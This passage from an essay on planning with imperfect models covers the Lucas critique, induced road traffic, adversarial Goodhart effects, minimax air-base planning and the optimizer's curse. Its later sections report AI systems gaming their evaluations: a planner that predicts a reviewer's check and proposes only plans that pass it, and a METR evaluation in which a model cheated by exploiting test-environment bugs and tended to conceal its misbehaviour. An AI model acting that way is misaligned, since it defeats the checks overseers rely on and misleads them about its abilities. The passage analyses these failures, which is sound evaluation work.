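Another example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard estimates treated any credit as permanent. A firm that expects the credit to end soon has a reason to bring purchases forward, much as shoppers do in a sale. In Lucas's model, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to

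1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)

where r is the cost of capital, d is the yearly depreciation rate, p is the chance that a credit in force will still be there next year, and q is the chance that an absent one will appear. With r = 0.14 and d = 0.15, a credit that firms think permanent (p = 1, q = 0) gives 0.29. A credit that lasts one year and returns after an average of five (p = 0, q = 0.2) gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. At the extreme of a credit that comes and goes every year, the ratio is about 7. These ratios are calculations from a simple model in which firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic delay to reduce them somewhat. They do show that the error can be large, and that it can make a policy look weaker than it is.

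Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, as their defenders could point out, but he attributed this to the forecasters' adjustments. Forecasters often re-estimated their equations and shifted the constants after a run of errors, so they were following θ as it drifted. That helps to predict the next few months under the present policy, but it doesn't reveal what θ would be under another one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper on planning with learned simulators, cites the Lucas critique as a case of the same general problem. It shows that a simulator with low prediction error can still rank two policies in the wrong order.

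Lucas concluded that using the models of the time to compare policies was invalid, however well the models fitted the data. He proposed treating a policy as a rule and estimating how people's behaviour depends on that rule. This can work only if people know and understand the rule, so he saw no way to forecast the effects of unannounced, improvised decisions. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* applied part of this advice to two existing models by letting expectations respond to the policy in simulations of different rates of money growth.

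The argument gives a reason to expect θ to move but doesn't show by how much. Keynesian economists questioned whether it explained why inflation and unemployment both rose in the 1970s. A planner needs at least a rough estimate of the change, because a small shift in θ may leave the best policy unchanged.

### A wider road fills up

Traffic is a convenient case for working out the size of the reaction, because drivers respond mostly to a single number, the trip time. Suppose a trip takes t = 10 + q/c minutes, where q is thousands of drivers a day and c is the road's capacity. Fewer people drive when the trip is slow, so q = 30 − t. With c = 1, both equations hold when the trip takes 20 minutes and 10 thousand people drive each day.

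The city considers doubling the capacity. A planner who assumes traffic will stay at 10 thousand drivers predicts a trip of 15 minutes, which saves each driver 5 minutes, or 50 thousand minutes a day in total. But at 15 minutes, 15 thousand people would want to drive, and the extra traffic would slow the road down. Solving the equations with c = 2 gives a trip of 16.7 minutes and 13.3 thousand drivers, so each driver saves only 3.3 minutes.

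The original drivers gain 33.3 thousand minutes in total. The 3.3 thousand new drivers also gain, since otherwise they would not have started driving. Their gains range from nearly the full 3.3 minutes, for the driver who was almost willing to drive before, to almost nothing for the least keen. On average they gain half the saving, or 5.6 thousand minutes in total. The overall benefit is therefore 38.9 thousand minutes, compared with a forecast of 50 thousand.

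In general, if a one-minute saving attracts b thousand drivers, and each thousand drivers add k minutes to the trip on the new road, then

actual saving = forecast saving / (1 + b × k)

Here b is 1 and k is 0.5, so the forecast saving of 5 minutes becomes 5/1.5, or about 3.3 minutes. The gap between the forecast and the actual saving depends on both numbers together. A road can attract many new drivers and still save all the forecast time if it has room for them. *The Appraisal of Highway Investments Under Fixed and Variable Demand* examines how the gap depends on similar quantities: the elasticity of demand, the way users' costs vary with traffic, and the policy itself.

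The error can also change which plan looks best. Suppose the same money could instead straighten a country road, saving 4.5 minutes a trip for a different 10 thousand drivers, and traffic there is too light to slow anyone. With traffic held fixed, straightening the country road saves 45 thousand minutes, less than the 50 thousand from widening the city road. If each minute saved again attracts a thousand drivers, the country road gains 4.5 thousand of them, the saving stays at 4.5 minutes a trip, and the benefit rises to 55.1 thousand minutes. A planner who held traffic fixed would choose the city road, with a regret of 16.2 thousand minutes.

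The forecast for doing nothing must also account for how drivers react to trip times. Suppose that by the opening year the population has grown and q = 36 − t, so 16 thousand people would drive at today's trip time of 20 minutes. Without the wider road, congestion would put some of them off driving. The trip would take 23 minutes without the wider road and 18.7 with it, a benefit of 65.7. A planner who fixes traffic at 16 thousand predicts 26 minutes without the wider road and 18 with it, a benefit of 128, which is almost twice the true figure. *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits* (Goodwin, 2026), a report for the UK Department for Transport, describes how a forecast that ignores drivers' reactions makes conditions look too bad without the project and too good with it.

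### A Copenhagen road, appraised twice

Induced traffic is transport researchers' term for the extra travel that a new road causes. Næss, Nicolaisen and Strand (2012), in *Traffic Forecasts Ignoring Induced Demand*, measured its effect on the appraisal of Nordhavnsvej, a planned 1.65-kilometre link in a congested part of Copenhagen. They had the consultancy that usually did such work in the area appraise the road twice. In one run, drivers could change only their route, while in the other, people could also change how often they travelled, where they went and whether they drove.

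| Effect of the road | Induced traffic ignored | Induced traffic included |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles a day on the new link | 21,740 | 22,820 |
| Value of time saved (million kroner) | 4,589 | 2,749 |
| Net present value (million kroner) | 2,157 | 403 |
| Internal rate of return | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| Change in CO2 (tons, opening year) | −897 | +1,525 |

Traffic on the link was only 5 per cent higher in the second run, but the value of the time saved was 40 per cent lower. The surrounding roads were already so close to capacity that a few more vehicles slowed everyone. On an average weekday, the existing car and truck drivers saved 525 fewer hours than in the first run, and the new drivers saved 43 hours.

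The study compared building one road with doing nothing, so it could not test whether a ranking of rival roads would change. In the second run, building the road still had a higher net present value than doing nothing, but by much less. The road reduced CO2 emissions in the first run and increased them in the second.

Both columns come from a model, so the study shows how sensitive an appraisal is to this assumption but cannot confirm what happened on the road. Næss and colleagues consider the second run conservative because it leaves out slower changes such as new housing and poorer bus services. They also ran a smaller test on a planned motorway in a less congested area outside the city. Induced traffic there was 10 to 11 per cent, twice the Copenhagen figure, but time savings fell by only 2.7 per cent. That fits the b × k formula, although the test covered only the first year, and the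 extra vehicles would make the motorway fill up sooner.

Evidence from roads after they open is harder to interpret. A review from the Victoria Transport Policy Institute cites a 2021 finding that traffic on London's M25 motorway rose by as much as 23 per cent within two to three years of a widening. Some of any such rise would have happened anyway. For about two decades, evaluators in England looked for induced traffic by comparing traffic on new roads with the original forecasts. Goodwin argues that this method tended to miss it, because national forecasts were too high throughout the period. If planners forecast 16 thousand vehicles without induced traffic and 15 thousand use the road, there seems to be no induced traffic. But if traffic on similar roads that nobody widened suggests that only 13 thousand would have used the road without the widening, the widening has added 2 thousand.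 National Highways, which runs England's main roads, adopted this kind of comparison in principle in 2024, and Goodwin found the first effects of the change in reports from February 2026.

### From a list to an equilibrium

The planner can begin by listing every quantity that the simulator takes as given. In the warehouse model these are the weekly sales of five pallets, the order fee and the storage price. The planner then notes whether the plan would change each one, and in which direction. Larger orders mean older fruit, and customers may buy less of it, so the sales figure needs checking. The order fee probably doesn't, unless the supplier charges by order size.

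Næss and colleagues list six things that a faster road trip can change: the route people take, the hour they travel, whether they drive, how much they travel overall, and, over the longer term, where they live and work and how good public transport is. Standard practice can leave out such changes. The UK Department for Transport's *TAG unit M2-1 variable demand modelling*, in a 2024 version since replaced, generally assumes that total freight traffic is fixed. Goodwin argues that the evidence no longer supports this assumption.

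The planner then needs a second relation for each quantity that changes, like q = 30 − t, and looks for values that satisfy both relations at once. When the simulator is too complicated for algebra, the planner can find these values by running it repeatedly. On the widened road, 10 thousand drivers give a trip of 15 minutes, which attracts 15 thousand drivers. The trip then takes 17.5 minutes, which reduces the number of drivers to 12.5 thousand. The guesses converge on 13.3 thousand. On the old road they wouldn't converge, since a guess of 11 thousand leads to 9 thousand and then back to 11 thousand. Averaging each new guess with the previous one fixes this.

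Every cost should be calculated from the same equilibrium. A member of the Danish parliament's transport committee told Næss and colleagues that politicians counted induced traffic in the finances of the Fehmarn Belt link, a planned toll crossing that needed the extra traffic to be viable, but were less keen to count it in the environmental assessments. The planner should also state which year the equilibrium describes, because drivers can change route within days but a town takes decades to spread along a motorway. Goodwin warns that even the best models give little indication of how long such effects take.

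### When to leave conditions fixed

This work takes time and data, and often it would not change the choice. The formula for the road gives a quick test. If b × k is 0.02, the reaction removes about 2 per cent of the saving, which is probably less than the other errors in the forecast. The Department for Transport's guidance similarly allows planners to use a simple elasticity model to check whether a fixed-demand appraisal would be acceptable.

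The reaction can also be large but similar for every option. Transport Scotland advises that planners can hold demand fixed when travel patterns are unlikely to differ significantly between the options. Næss and colleagues similarly consider cost-benefit analysis less suspect for comparing layouts of a road than for deciding whether to build it. A reaction that all the layouts provoke has little effect on their ranking, but it does affect how they compare with not building the road, which doesn't provoke it.

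When the reaction is hard to estimate, the planner can use a method proposed by Szarata et al. (2020), which is to find the amount of induced traffic that would reduce a project's benefit to zero and then consider how likely that amount is. On the widened road, traffic would have to double to 20 thousand before the trip took 20 minutes again. If the widening costs the equivalent of 30 thousand minutes a day, the time saved by the original drivers alone outweighs that cost until traffic passes 14 thousand, an increase of 40 per cent. A planner who is confident that traffic will grow by less than that can approve the project without a full demand model.

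The plan may be too small to change anything. One warehouse won't change the price of fruit, and one turbine hardly slows the wind. Goodwin is wary of applying this argument to small road schemes, because it can cause problems of scale and consistency. To see how this can happen at the wind farm, suppose the company has 25 turbines and measures the wind again before adding one more. The measurement correctly shows that a turbine in the present wind would produce 0.42. The new turbine slows the wind a little and produces 0.41, so the forecast for it was nearly right. But the existing 25 turbines together lose slightly more than 0.41, so the site's total output falls.

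## Allowing for other people and agents who react

Drivers who move to a wider road respond to the trip time and would gain nothing by spoiling the city's forecast. Other people care how a planner measures and chooses, because the choice brings them money, work or safety. Manheim and Garrabrant call the failures such people cause adversarial Goodhart and divide them into two families. In adversarial misalignment, an agent with its own goals acts independently of the planner, knowing what the planner will select for. In a cobra effect, the planner rewards the agent according to the measure, and the agent raises the measure in a way the planner did not intend.

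### Agents who know what the planner will pick

Manheim and Garrabrant connect adversarial misalignment with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. Their simplest model has two lines:

planner's measure = planner's goal + X

agent's measure = agent's goal × X

X is the error in the planner's measure. The agent chooses its own measure after seeing the planner's, and uses it to decide which options the planner sees.

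Suppose a wind company asks a consultant for a shortlist of sites, and the consultant wants it to build on a cousin's land. The true average wind is 7 metres per second at the cousin's sites and 8 at all the others. Each site has had a one-week survey, which reads 1 too high if the week was windy and 1 too low if it was calm. The consultant knows from regional weather records which weeks were windy. He or she shortlists only the cousin's sites surveyed in windy weeks, which read 8, and other sites surveyed in calm weeks, which read 7. The company picks the site with the highest reading, so it builds on the cousin's land. From the full list, it would have picked a site with a reading of 9 and a true wind of 8. Because power rises with the cube of wind speed, the company loses a third of the output it would have had.

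Nobody falsified a reading. If windy and calm weeks were equally common for both groups, the shortlist keeps half of the cousin's sites and half of everyone else's, so an auditor who counted the owners would find no bias. The bias appears only when the company selects for high readings. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about their model, in which the agent's measure can be uncorrelated with the agent's goal until the planner makes a selection. A second survey of the chosen site would reveal the disappointment, because it would show a wind of 7 where the company expected 8. To discover the regret, the company would have to survey the sites that the consultant left out.

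### Agents paid by the measure

The cobra effect takes its name from a story about colonial India. British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the scheme ended with more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the situation "supposed", so the story is safer as an illustration than as evidence.

Suppose hunters bring in 100 wild cobras a month for each unit of reward, and breeding a cobra costs 5. The city has tried rewards of 1 to 4 per cobra, and the records fit a straight line perfectly. A planner who extends the line expects a reward of 6 to remove 600 wild cobras a month. But at 6 a breeder makes a profit of 1 on every snake, so breeders will supply as many as the city is willing to pay for.

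In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, breeding is an additional cause of the measure, which the planner ignored because it was constant in the records, at zero for every reward below 5. More records of the same kind would not have helped, but the planner could have asked how much it costs to produce a dead cobra without removing a wild one. The reward has to stay below that cost. If 400 cobras a month are too few, the city has to make breeding more expensive or pay for something that breeders can't supply, such as a fall in snakebites.

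Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this normal cobra effect from a non-causal one, in which the agent selects without changing anything in the world. If the wind company pays surveyors a bonus for high readings, a surveyor can test ten spots in a field and report the windiest. Every reading is genuine, but the reported one has a larger error than the company allowed for.

### Why an opponent differs from a random hazard

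Breeders and consultants act for their own gain and harm the planner as a side effect. The arithmetic is simplest for an enemy who wants to cause that harm. Suppose an air force can build one large base, which costs 10 and puts 80 of value at risk, or four small ones, which cost 40 in total and each put 20 at risk.

| Threat | One base | Four bases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of fire at each site | 10 + 8 = 18 | 40 + 8 = 48 |
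| Enemy destroys one site of its choice | 10 + 80 = 90 | 40 + 20 = 60 |

The expected loss from fire is 8 whether the aircraft are at one base or spread over four, because spreading them makes fires more frequent but each fire less damaging. Against fire, the extra bases therefore only add 30 to the total cost. An enemy, however, attacks the most valuable site, so spreading the aircraft cuts the loss in an attack from 80 to 20, a saving that exceeds the extra 30. A planner who entered enemy attack in the simulator as a 10 per cent hazard would build one base and have a regret of 30 once the attack came.

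In general, if C(x, a) is the true cost of plan x when the opponent replies with a, the planner should look for

minimum over x of [maximum over a of C(x, a)]

For each plan, the planner finds the opponent's most damaging reply. It then chooses the plan for which that reply does the least damage. It shouldn't test every plan against the same reply, because the opponent chooses after seeing the plan.

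The rule treats the attack as certain. If an attack comes with probability q, the totals are 10 + 80q for one base and 40 + 20q for four, so four bases are better only when q is above one half. But q can depend on the plan, because one base that holds everything is a more tempting target.

The planner also needs to know what the opponent can do. If the enemy has two bombs, the total for four bases rises to 80, which is still below the single base's 90. With three bombs it rises to 100, and the single base is better again.

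Many opponents are not trying to do the most damage. Suppose a firm can afford one lock. Its paper records would cost 50 to replace and are worthless to a thief, while its copper cable would cost 20 to replace and is easy to sell. If the firm follows the minimax rule, which minimises the maximum loss, it locks up the records and accepts a loss of 20. A planner who knows what thieves want will lock up the cable and lose nothing. That planner has replaced the maximum with C(x, a*), where a* is the reply the opponent likes best. This gives a better plan if the planner is right about the opponent, but if the intruder is a vandal, the firm loses 50.

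### Where to base the bombers

After its first bomber study failed, RAND turned to narrower questions, including where to base a fleet that the Air Force had already chosen. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) examined the basing question for 1956 to 1961. Most of the fleet would be B-47s, which could attack targets up to 1,750 nautical miles from base without refuelling. The bases in the United States were 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from the targets in the Soviet Union.

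The study compared three main ways of covering the distance. The bombers could move to overseas bases when war broke out and operate from there. They could stay at bases in the United States and refuel in the air from tankers. Or they could stay in the United States and land overseas only briefly to refuel.

Wohlstetter and colleagues found that the closest possible bases were best when they considered only distance to the target. With refuelling in the air, reaching targets 3,600 miles away cost three times as much as reaching targets within 1,750 miles, and reaching targets 5,200 miles away cost ten times as much. But a base close to the Soviet Union was also within easy reach of Soviet bombers.

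They therefore calculated what each system would cost over three years if it had to destroy a fixed set of industrial targets while under attack. The Soviet side struck first and, at each level of attack, made the best use of its bombs against that system. This best response is the inner maximum of the minimax rule. The low level of attack assumed that the Soviet Union would use 30 atomic bombs against the bombers, and the high level assumed 240.

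| Basing system (extra cost in billions of dollars) | Low attack | Moderate attack | High attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bases, refuelling in the air | 36.0 | 41.8 | 59.6 |
| US bases, refuelling on the ground overseas | 18.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 |
| Overseas operating bases | 28.4 | 42.5 | 59.8 |

Overseas bases fall from second place to last as the attack grows, because the Air Force has to buy more and more bombers to replace those it loses on the ground. These replacements make up 580 of the overseas system's 1,937 bombers at the low level of attack and 3,020 of 4,313 at the high level. For ground refuelling, they make up 40 of 1,270 and 913 of 2,263.

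The overseas system in the table already has better radar, stronger air defences and more widely spaced aircraft than the Air Force had planned. Wohlstetter and colleagues concluded that the Air Force's original plan, which lacked these improvements, could destroy fewer targets than any other system they examined. The Air Force had designed that plan when Soviet atomic forces were small.

Refuelling on the ground is cheapest at every level in the table, and a rough subtraction suggests that it would have been cheapest even without a Soviet attack. Without the bombers that replace ground losses, the overseas system costs about 22.7 at the low level and ground refuelling about 17.9, although both figures still include the cost of defending the bases. Soviet attack widens that gap from about 5 to nearly 30, but the table gives less support to the idea that the enemy's reply reverses the whole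 ranking.

The reversal between overseas bases and refuelling in the air is also narrow, at 0.7 for a moderate attack and 0.2 for a high one. For the overseas system alone, Wohlstetter and colleagues assumed that in a high attack the enemy delivers two strikes for each one the system delivers. They did so because a damaged base takes longer to launch its next strike. They also left out some damage that would have made overseas bases look worse, such as the loss of fuel and repair facilities.

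Ground refuelling did well because it gave the enemy little to hit. A bomber would spend only two or three hours on a refuelling base near the Soviet border. The plan called for many more bases than the traffic needed, with irregular visits and feints, so the enemy would usually bomb an empty runway. In the earlier example, suppose the air force keeps its aircraft out of reach and sends them all to one of the four bases, chosen at random, for one hour in ten. An enemy with one bomb who can't tell where or when they will land has a one-in-forty chance of destroying 80 aircraft, an expected loss of 2.

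Building more operating bases would not have given the same protection, because the Soviet Union could match them by building more bombs. A ring of intermediate bases, set partway back, cost 32.0 at the low level and 50.2 at the moderate one, more than the forward bases in both cases. The greater distance reduced the number of attacks the enemy could mount, but one atomic bomb could destroy the aircraft on a base, and the intermediate bases were still outside the radar network that would have given them time to evacuate.

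No war tested these forecasts, so nobody can calculate the disappointment or the regret. Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged that overseas bases would look better if Soviet atomic forces proved much smaller than expected. Their case for ground refuelling rests partly on that uncertainty, because between the low and high levels of attack the cost of ground refuelling rose by 12 billion dollars, while the cost of overseas bases rose by 31 billion.

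### A planner that works on its own scorer

The agents so far have been people and governments. A planning system can also raise its own score by interfering with whatever produces the score, but it is less clear what to call this failure. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the term for cases where "the policy actively manipulates the proxy". In their experiments, the policy is a language model and the proxy is a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They thought their language models were too weak for adversarial strategies, so they did not expect the curves they measured (covered in a later section) to capture this effect.

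Manheim and Garrabrant would classify the same act differently depending on who performs it. If a teacher changes pupils' test scores, the scores no longer measure learning, whether the teacher is also the regulator or is an agent working under one. Manheim and Garrabrant call the first case metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart, and treat the second as a separate, adversarial case.

A trained AI system is hard to place in this scheme. Its developers reward it for high scores, which resembles the incentive in a cobra effect, but the comparison holds only if the system has goals of its own. A high score can't establish that, because ordinary search software can also find plans that score well through an error in the model, with no opponent involved.

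The label matters most when someone must decide how far to trust a check. Suppose 20 faulty plans score well and a reviewer's check catches 18 of them. If the planner is equally likely to propose any of the 20, one faulty proposal in ten gets through. If it can predict the check and selects plans that will pass, it always proposes one of the other two, and the check catches nothing. The reviewer is then in the same position as the air force in the base example.

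Software without goals can produce the same result if its operator keeps sending rejected plans back for another try, because the check then becomes part of the search. A check that never feeds back into the search is safe from such software, but it may not be safe from an agent that has worked out that the check exists. Gao and colleagues give a related warning that the trends they measured may no longer hold once systems are capable of adversarial strategies.

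A reviewer can act on this without settling whether the system has goals. The reviewer only needs to find out what information about the check the system can get, and whether it behaves differently when it has that information.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It counts a run as cheating, whatever the model's goals, if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

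METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. An engineer can safely discard readings from a faulty sensor if the faults are unrelated to what it measures, but here the loss fell on the tasks that mattered most to the estimate. With those runs discarded, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

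These results do not show that the model was an adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. METR notes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. But it observed the model reasoning about the test environment, and it reports that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post. It says the review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

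METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer detected cases could mean either that models misbehave less or that they hide it better. METR says that distinguishing between the two requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional evaluation before release does not provide.

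## Why the chosen plan costs more than forecast

A plan can cost more than its forecast even when nobody reacts to it or tries to mislead the planner. Suppose a planner compares several plans using a model whose errors average zero for each plan. The forecast for the plan with the lowest predicted cost will still be too low on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Brown had noted it in finance in 1974, and Harrison and March in management research in 1984, but Smith and Winkler thought few people in their own field, decision analysis, knew of it. It is the same regressional Goodhart effect as in the example of the wind company that picked the best of a hundred one-week surveys.

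### Unbiased forecasts and a biased winner

Suppose a firm has ten designs for a new depot. Each would really cost 100, and the model's forecasts have independent, normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. If the firm picks the design with the lowest forecast, it budgets 84.6 on average and pays 100. The forecasts differ only in their errors, so the lowest one usually belongs to a design whose cost the model underestimated.

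The proof takes a few lines and doesn't need normal or independent errors. Let C(x) be the true cost of plan x and m(x) its model cost, and suppose that m(x) equals C(x) on average for every plan. Call the chosen plan k and the truly cheapest plan b. Then

m(k) ≤ m(b), because the planner chose the lowest model cost

C(k) ≥ C(b), because b is the cheapest plan

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

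C(k) − m(k) ≥ C(b) − m(b)

The left side is the disappointment, and the right side is the error for one fixed plan, which averages zero. So the average disappointment is never negative, and it is positive if the errors sometimes make another plan's forecast lower than b's.

For equally good plans with independent normal errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with 3 plans, 1.54 with 10 and 2.51 with 100. The disappointment grows slowly with the number of plans, but a computer search can score far more than a hundred. Errors that all the plans share don't add to the average disappointment. If part of the depot error comes from the price of steel, which affects every design equally, that part can't influence the choice. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 8 and the independent error has one of 6, the total is still 10, but the average disappointment with ten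 designs falls from 15.4 to 9.2.

Disappointment also shrinks when the plans' true costs differ, because errors then decide the choice less often. Smith and Winkler simulated three alternatives with evenly spaced true values and errors with a standard deviation of 1. They published corrected figures in 2007.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best | Average disappointment, as first published | Average disappointment, corrected |
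|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The note mentions only an error in the simulation. The old figures are consistent with comparing the winning estimate to the true value of the best alternative instead of the chosen one. At a gap of 1, the planner loses 0.32 on average by sometimes picking a worse alternative, which matches the difference between 0.54 and 0.22. If this explanation is right, the old figures left out that average loss, known as regret.

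The depot firm has no regret, because all its designs cost the same. A post on a statistics blog, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, makes the general point that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate and does not mean that the decision was bad. The estimate still matters for budgeting. If the firm builds twenty depots this way, it budgets 1,692 and pays 2,000. The errors don't cancel across projects, because each winning forecast is too low for the same reason. In the comments, a reader compares this to bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost of the work, and the post's author replies that this is known as the winner's curse.

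Accepting every plan that looks good enough doesn't prevent overruns. Suppose a budget office approves any design with a forecast below 90, and all the designs really cost 100. The approved designs have an average forecast of 84.7, so they cost 15.3 more than forecast on average, about the same overrun as from picking the best of ten. The average overrun doesn't depend on how many designs are submitted, because the office approves only designs whose forecasts are too low. A 2013 working paper is titled *The Satisficer's Curse*, a satisficer being someone who settles for any option that meets a set standard.

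### Correcting the forecast

Smith and Winkler propose that planners adjust their estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The planner starts with a prior, a description of what plans of this kind usually cost, and lets the forecast move that figure only as far as its accuracy justifies. If true costs and errors are both normal, the corrected forecast is

prior mean + w × (forecast − prior mean), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

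Here s is the standard deviation of true costs among such plans and e is the standard deviation of the forecast's error. An exact forecast has a weight w of 1 and needs no correction. As the error grows, w falls towards zero and the corrected forecast approaches the prior mean.

Suppose plans of this kind cost 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Plan A is a new design with a rough forecast, and plan B is a familiar one that the firm has studied in detail.

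| Plan | Forecast | Error (standard deviation) | Weight | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0.2 | 96 |
| B | 88 | 5 | 0.8 | 90.4 |

A's forecast cost is 8 lower than B's before correction but 5.6 higher after it. A planner who uses uncorrected forecasts will tend to prefer the plans that the model describes worst. If every forecast has the same accuracy and the same prior, the correction moves each one the same fraction of the way towards the mean, which changes the budget but not the ranking.

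A corrected forecast is a plan's average true cost, given all the original forecasts. The planner chooses using only those forecasts, so knowing which plan it chose adds no further information. The chosen plan's average true cost therefore equals its corrected forecast, which means the correction removes the average disappointment.

This correction depends on the prior being right. If such plans really cost 110 on average, the corrected forecasts should have been 104 for A and 92.4 for B. The mistake in the prior shifts A's figure by 8 and B's by only 2, because A's figure depends mostly on the prior. If the standard deviation of true costs were above about 23, a forecast of 80 would be less surprising and need less correction, and A would again have the lower forecast.

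A planner can estimate both numbers from the actual costs of completed plans. A prior based on these costs also has an advantage over one taken from the model, because it reflects costs that the model omits. But a single average, like the flat spoilage allowance in the warehouse, can correct the budget and still leave the planner with the wrong plan.

### What the correction cannot restore

Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional Goodhart as unavoidable for any inexact metric. This is compatible with the advice to just use Bayes, because the two claims concern different losses. Suppose the ten depot designs do differ, with true costs that have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the forecast errors also have a standard deviation of 10. The lowest forecast is then 78.2 on average. The Bayesian correction raises it to 89.1, which is what the chosen design costs on average,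 so the plan no longer tends to cost more than forecast.

The cheapest of the ten designs costs 84.6 on average, so a regret of 4.5 remains. The correction can't reduce it, because the forecasts are all equally accurate and correcting them doesn't change their order. If the firm halves the error to 5 by measuring better, the regret falls to 1.6.

Where accuracy differs between plans, the correction also improves the choice, but it can't supply the missing information. In the earlier example, plan B is the better choice, yet A would turn out to have the lower true cost about 29 per cent of the time. The average regret is 1.8 for choosing B and 7.4 for choosing A. A Bayesian planner chooses B and avoids the extra 5.6, but Manheim and Garrabrant are right that some loss remains.

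Demski and Garrabrant raise a deeper problem with Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a collection of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. An agent's model has to be simpler than its world, so the true world isn't in the collection, which undermines several of the usual guarantees of Bayesian methods. For the depot firm, the problem is a prior or an error size that is wrong in a way nobody has thought of. The correction may still help, but the proof that disappointment averages zero no longer applies.

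### When extreme errors are common

With normal errors, a very low forecast is always good evidence of a low true cost, even though the true cost will probably be higher than forecast. This can fail if extreme errors are common. Suppose half of the plans cost 90 and half cost 110, and the model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that one forecast in a hundred has a gross error, such as a misplaced decimal point, that makes it equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, whatever the plan's true cost.

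| Forecast | Average true cost, normal errors only | Average true cost, with gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| 80 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| 60 | 90.0 | 93.1 |
| 40 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

Plans with lower forecasts are cheaper in both columns until the forecast falls to about 80. Almost every forecast of 40 comes from a gross error, so a plan with that forecast is as likely to be expensive as cheap. A firm that compares ten plans will probably see no gross errors and pick a plan that costs 90. If it compares a thousand, it will see about ten gross errors, and the lowest forecast will almost certainly be one of them. The true cost of the plan it picks will then average 100, no better than choosing at random.

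El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a measure as the goal plus an error independent of it, with higher values better. For several kinds of error, they calculate the average value of the goal among the options with the highest measures as selection becomes stricter. Lower costs are better, so in planning the errors that matter are those that make a cost look too low.

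If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the goal keeps improving as selection gets stricter. The correlation between goal and measure among the selected options falls to zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal has a fixed range and the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the goal improves up to a point and then levels off.

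Power-law errors are even worse, because the chance of an error larger than x falls only as a power of x, which makes very large errors far more common than under a normal distribution. If the goal can vary only within a fixed range, stricter selection first improves its expected value and then worsens it. In the limit, the expected value returns to the average of all the options, the same as with no selection.

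The decline occurs because, under a power law, errors that exceed a higher level also exceed it by more on average. In one such distribution, errors above a given level average one and a half times that level. Suppose a planner considers only plans with forecasts below 50. A plan with a true cost of 90 must be underestimated by more than 40 to qualify, and one with a true cost of 110 by more than 60. The average errors among the plans that qualify are then 60 and 90, so the plans that truly cost 110 have an average forecast of 20, while those that truly cost 90 have an average forecast of 30.

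Even when the errors are heavy-tailed, the measure can remain an excellent guide to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that this happens when both the goal and the errors follow power laws and extreme values are sufficiently more common in the goal. A planner therefore has to compare how far true costs vary with how far the errors do. A forecast of one tenth of the usual cost is believable in a field where some plans really do cost that little.

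El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even mild selection on an imperfect measure can cause harm. By their rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, a measure with a 0.9 correlation with the goal is safe only for picking the top half of options, and picking the top 1 per cent would need a correlation of 0.99995. But their examples vary widely. In one with power laws for both goal and error, harm appeared only once selection reached about one option in four million. The rule is therefore more useful as a warning about trusting a high correlation than as a guide to where to stop selecting.

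El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much users' tastes shift towards what the system shows them. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539. They do not treat this as compelling evidence about real systems. The score they used rises very steeply when a recommendation matches the user's taste almost exactly, which makes extreme values more likely.

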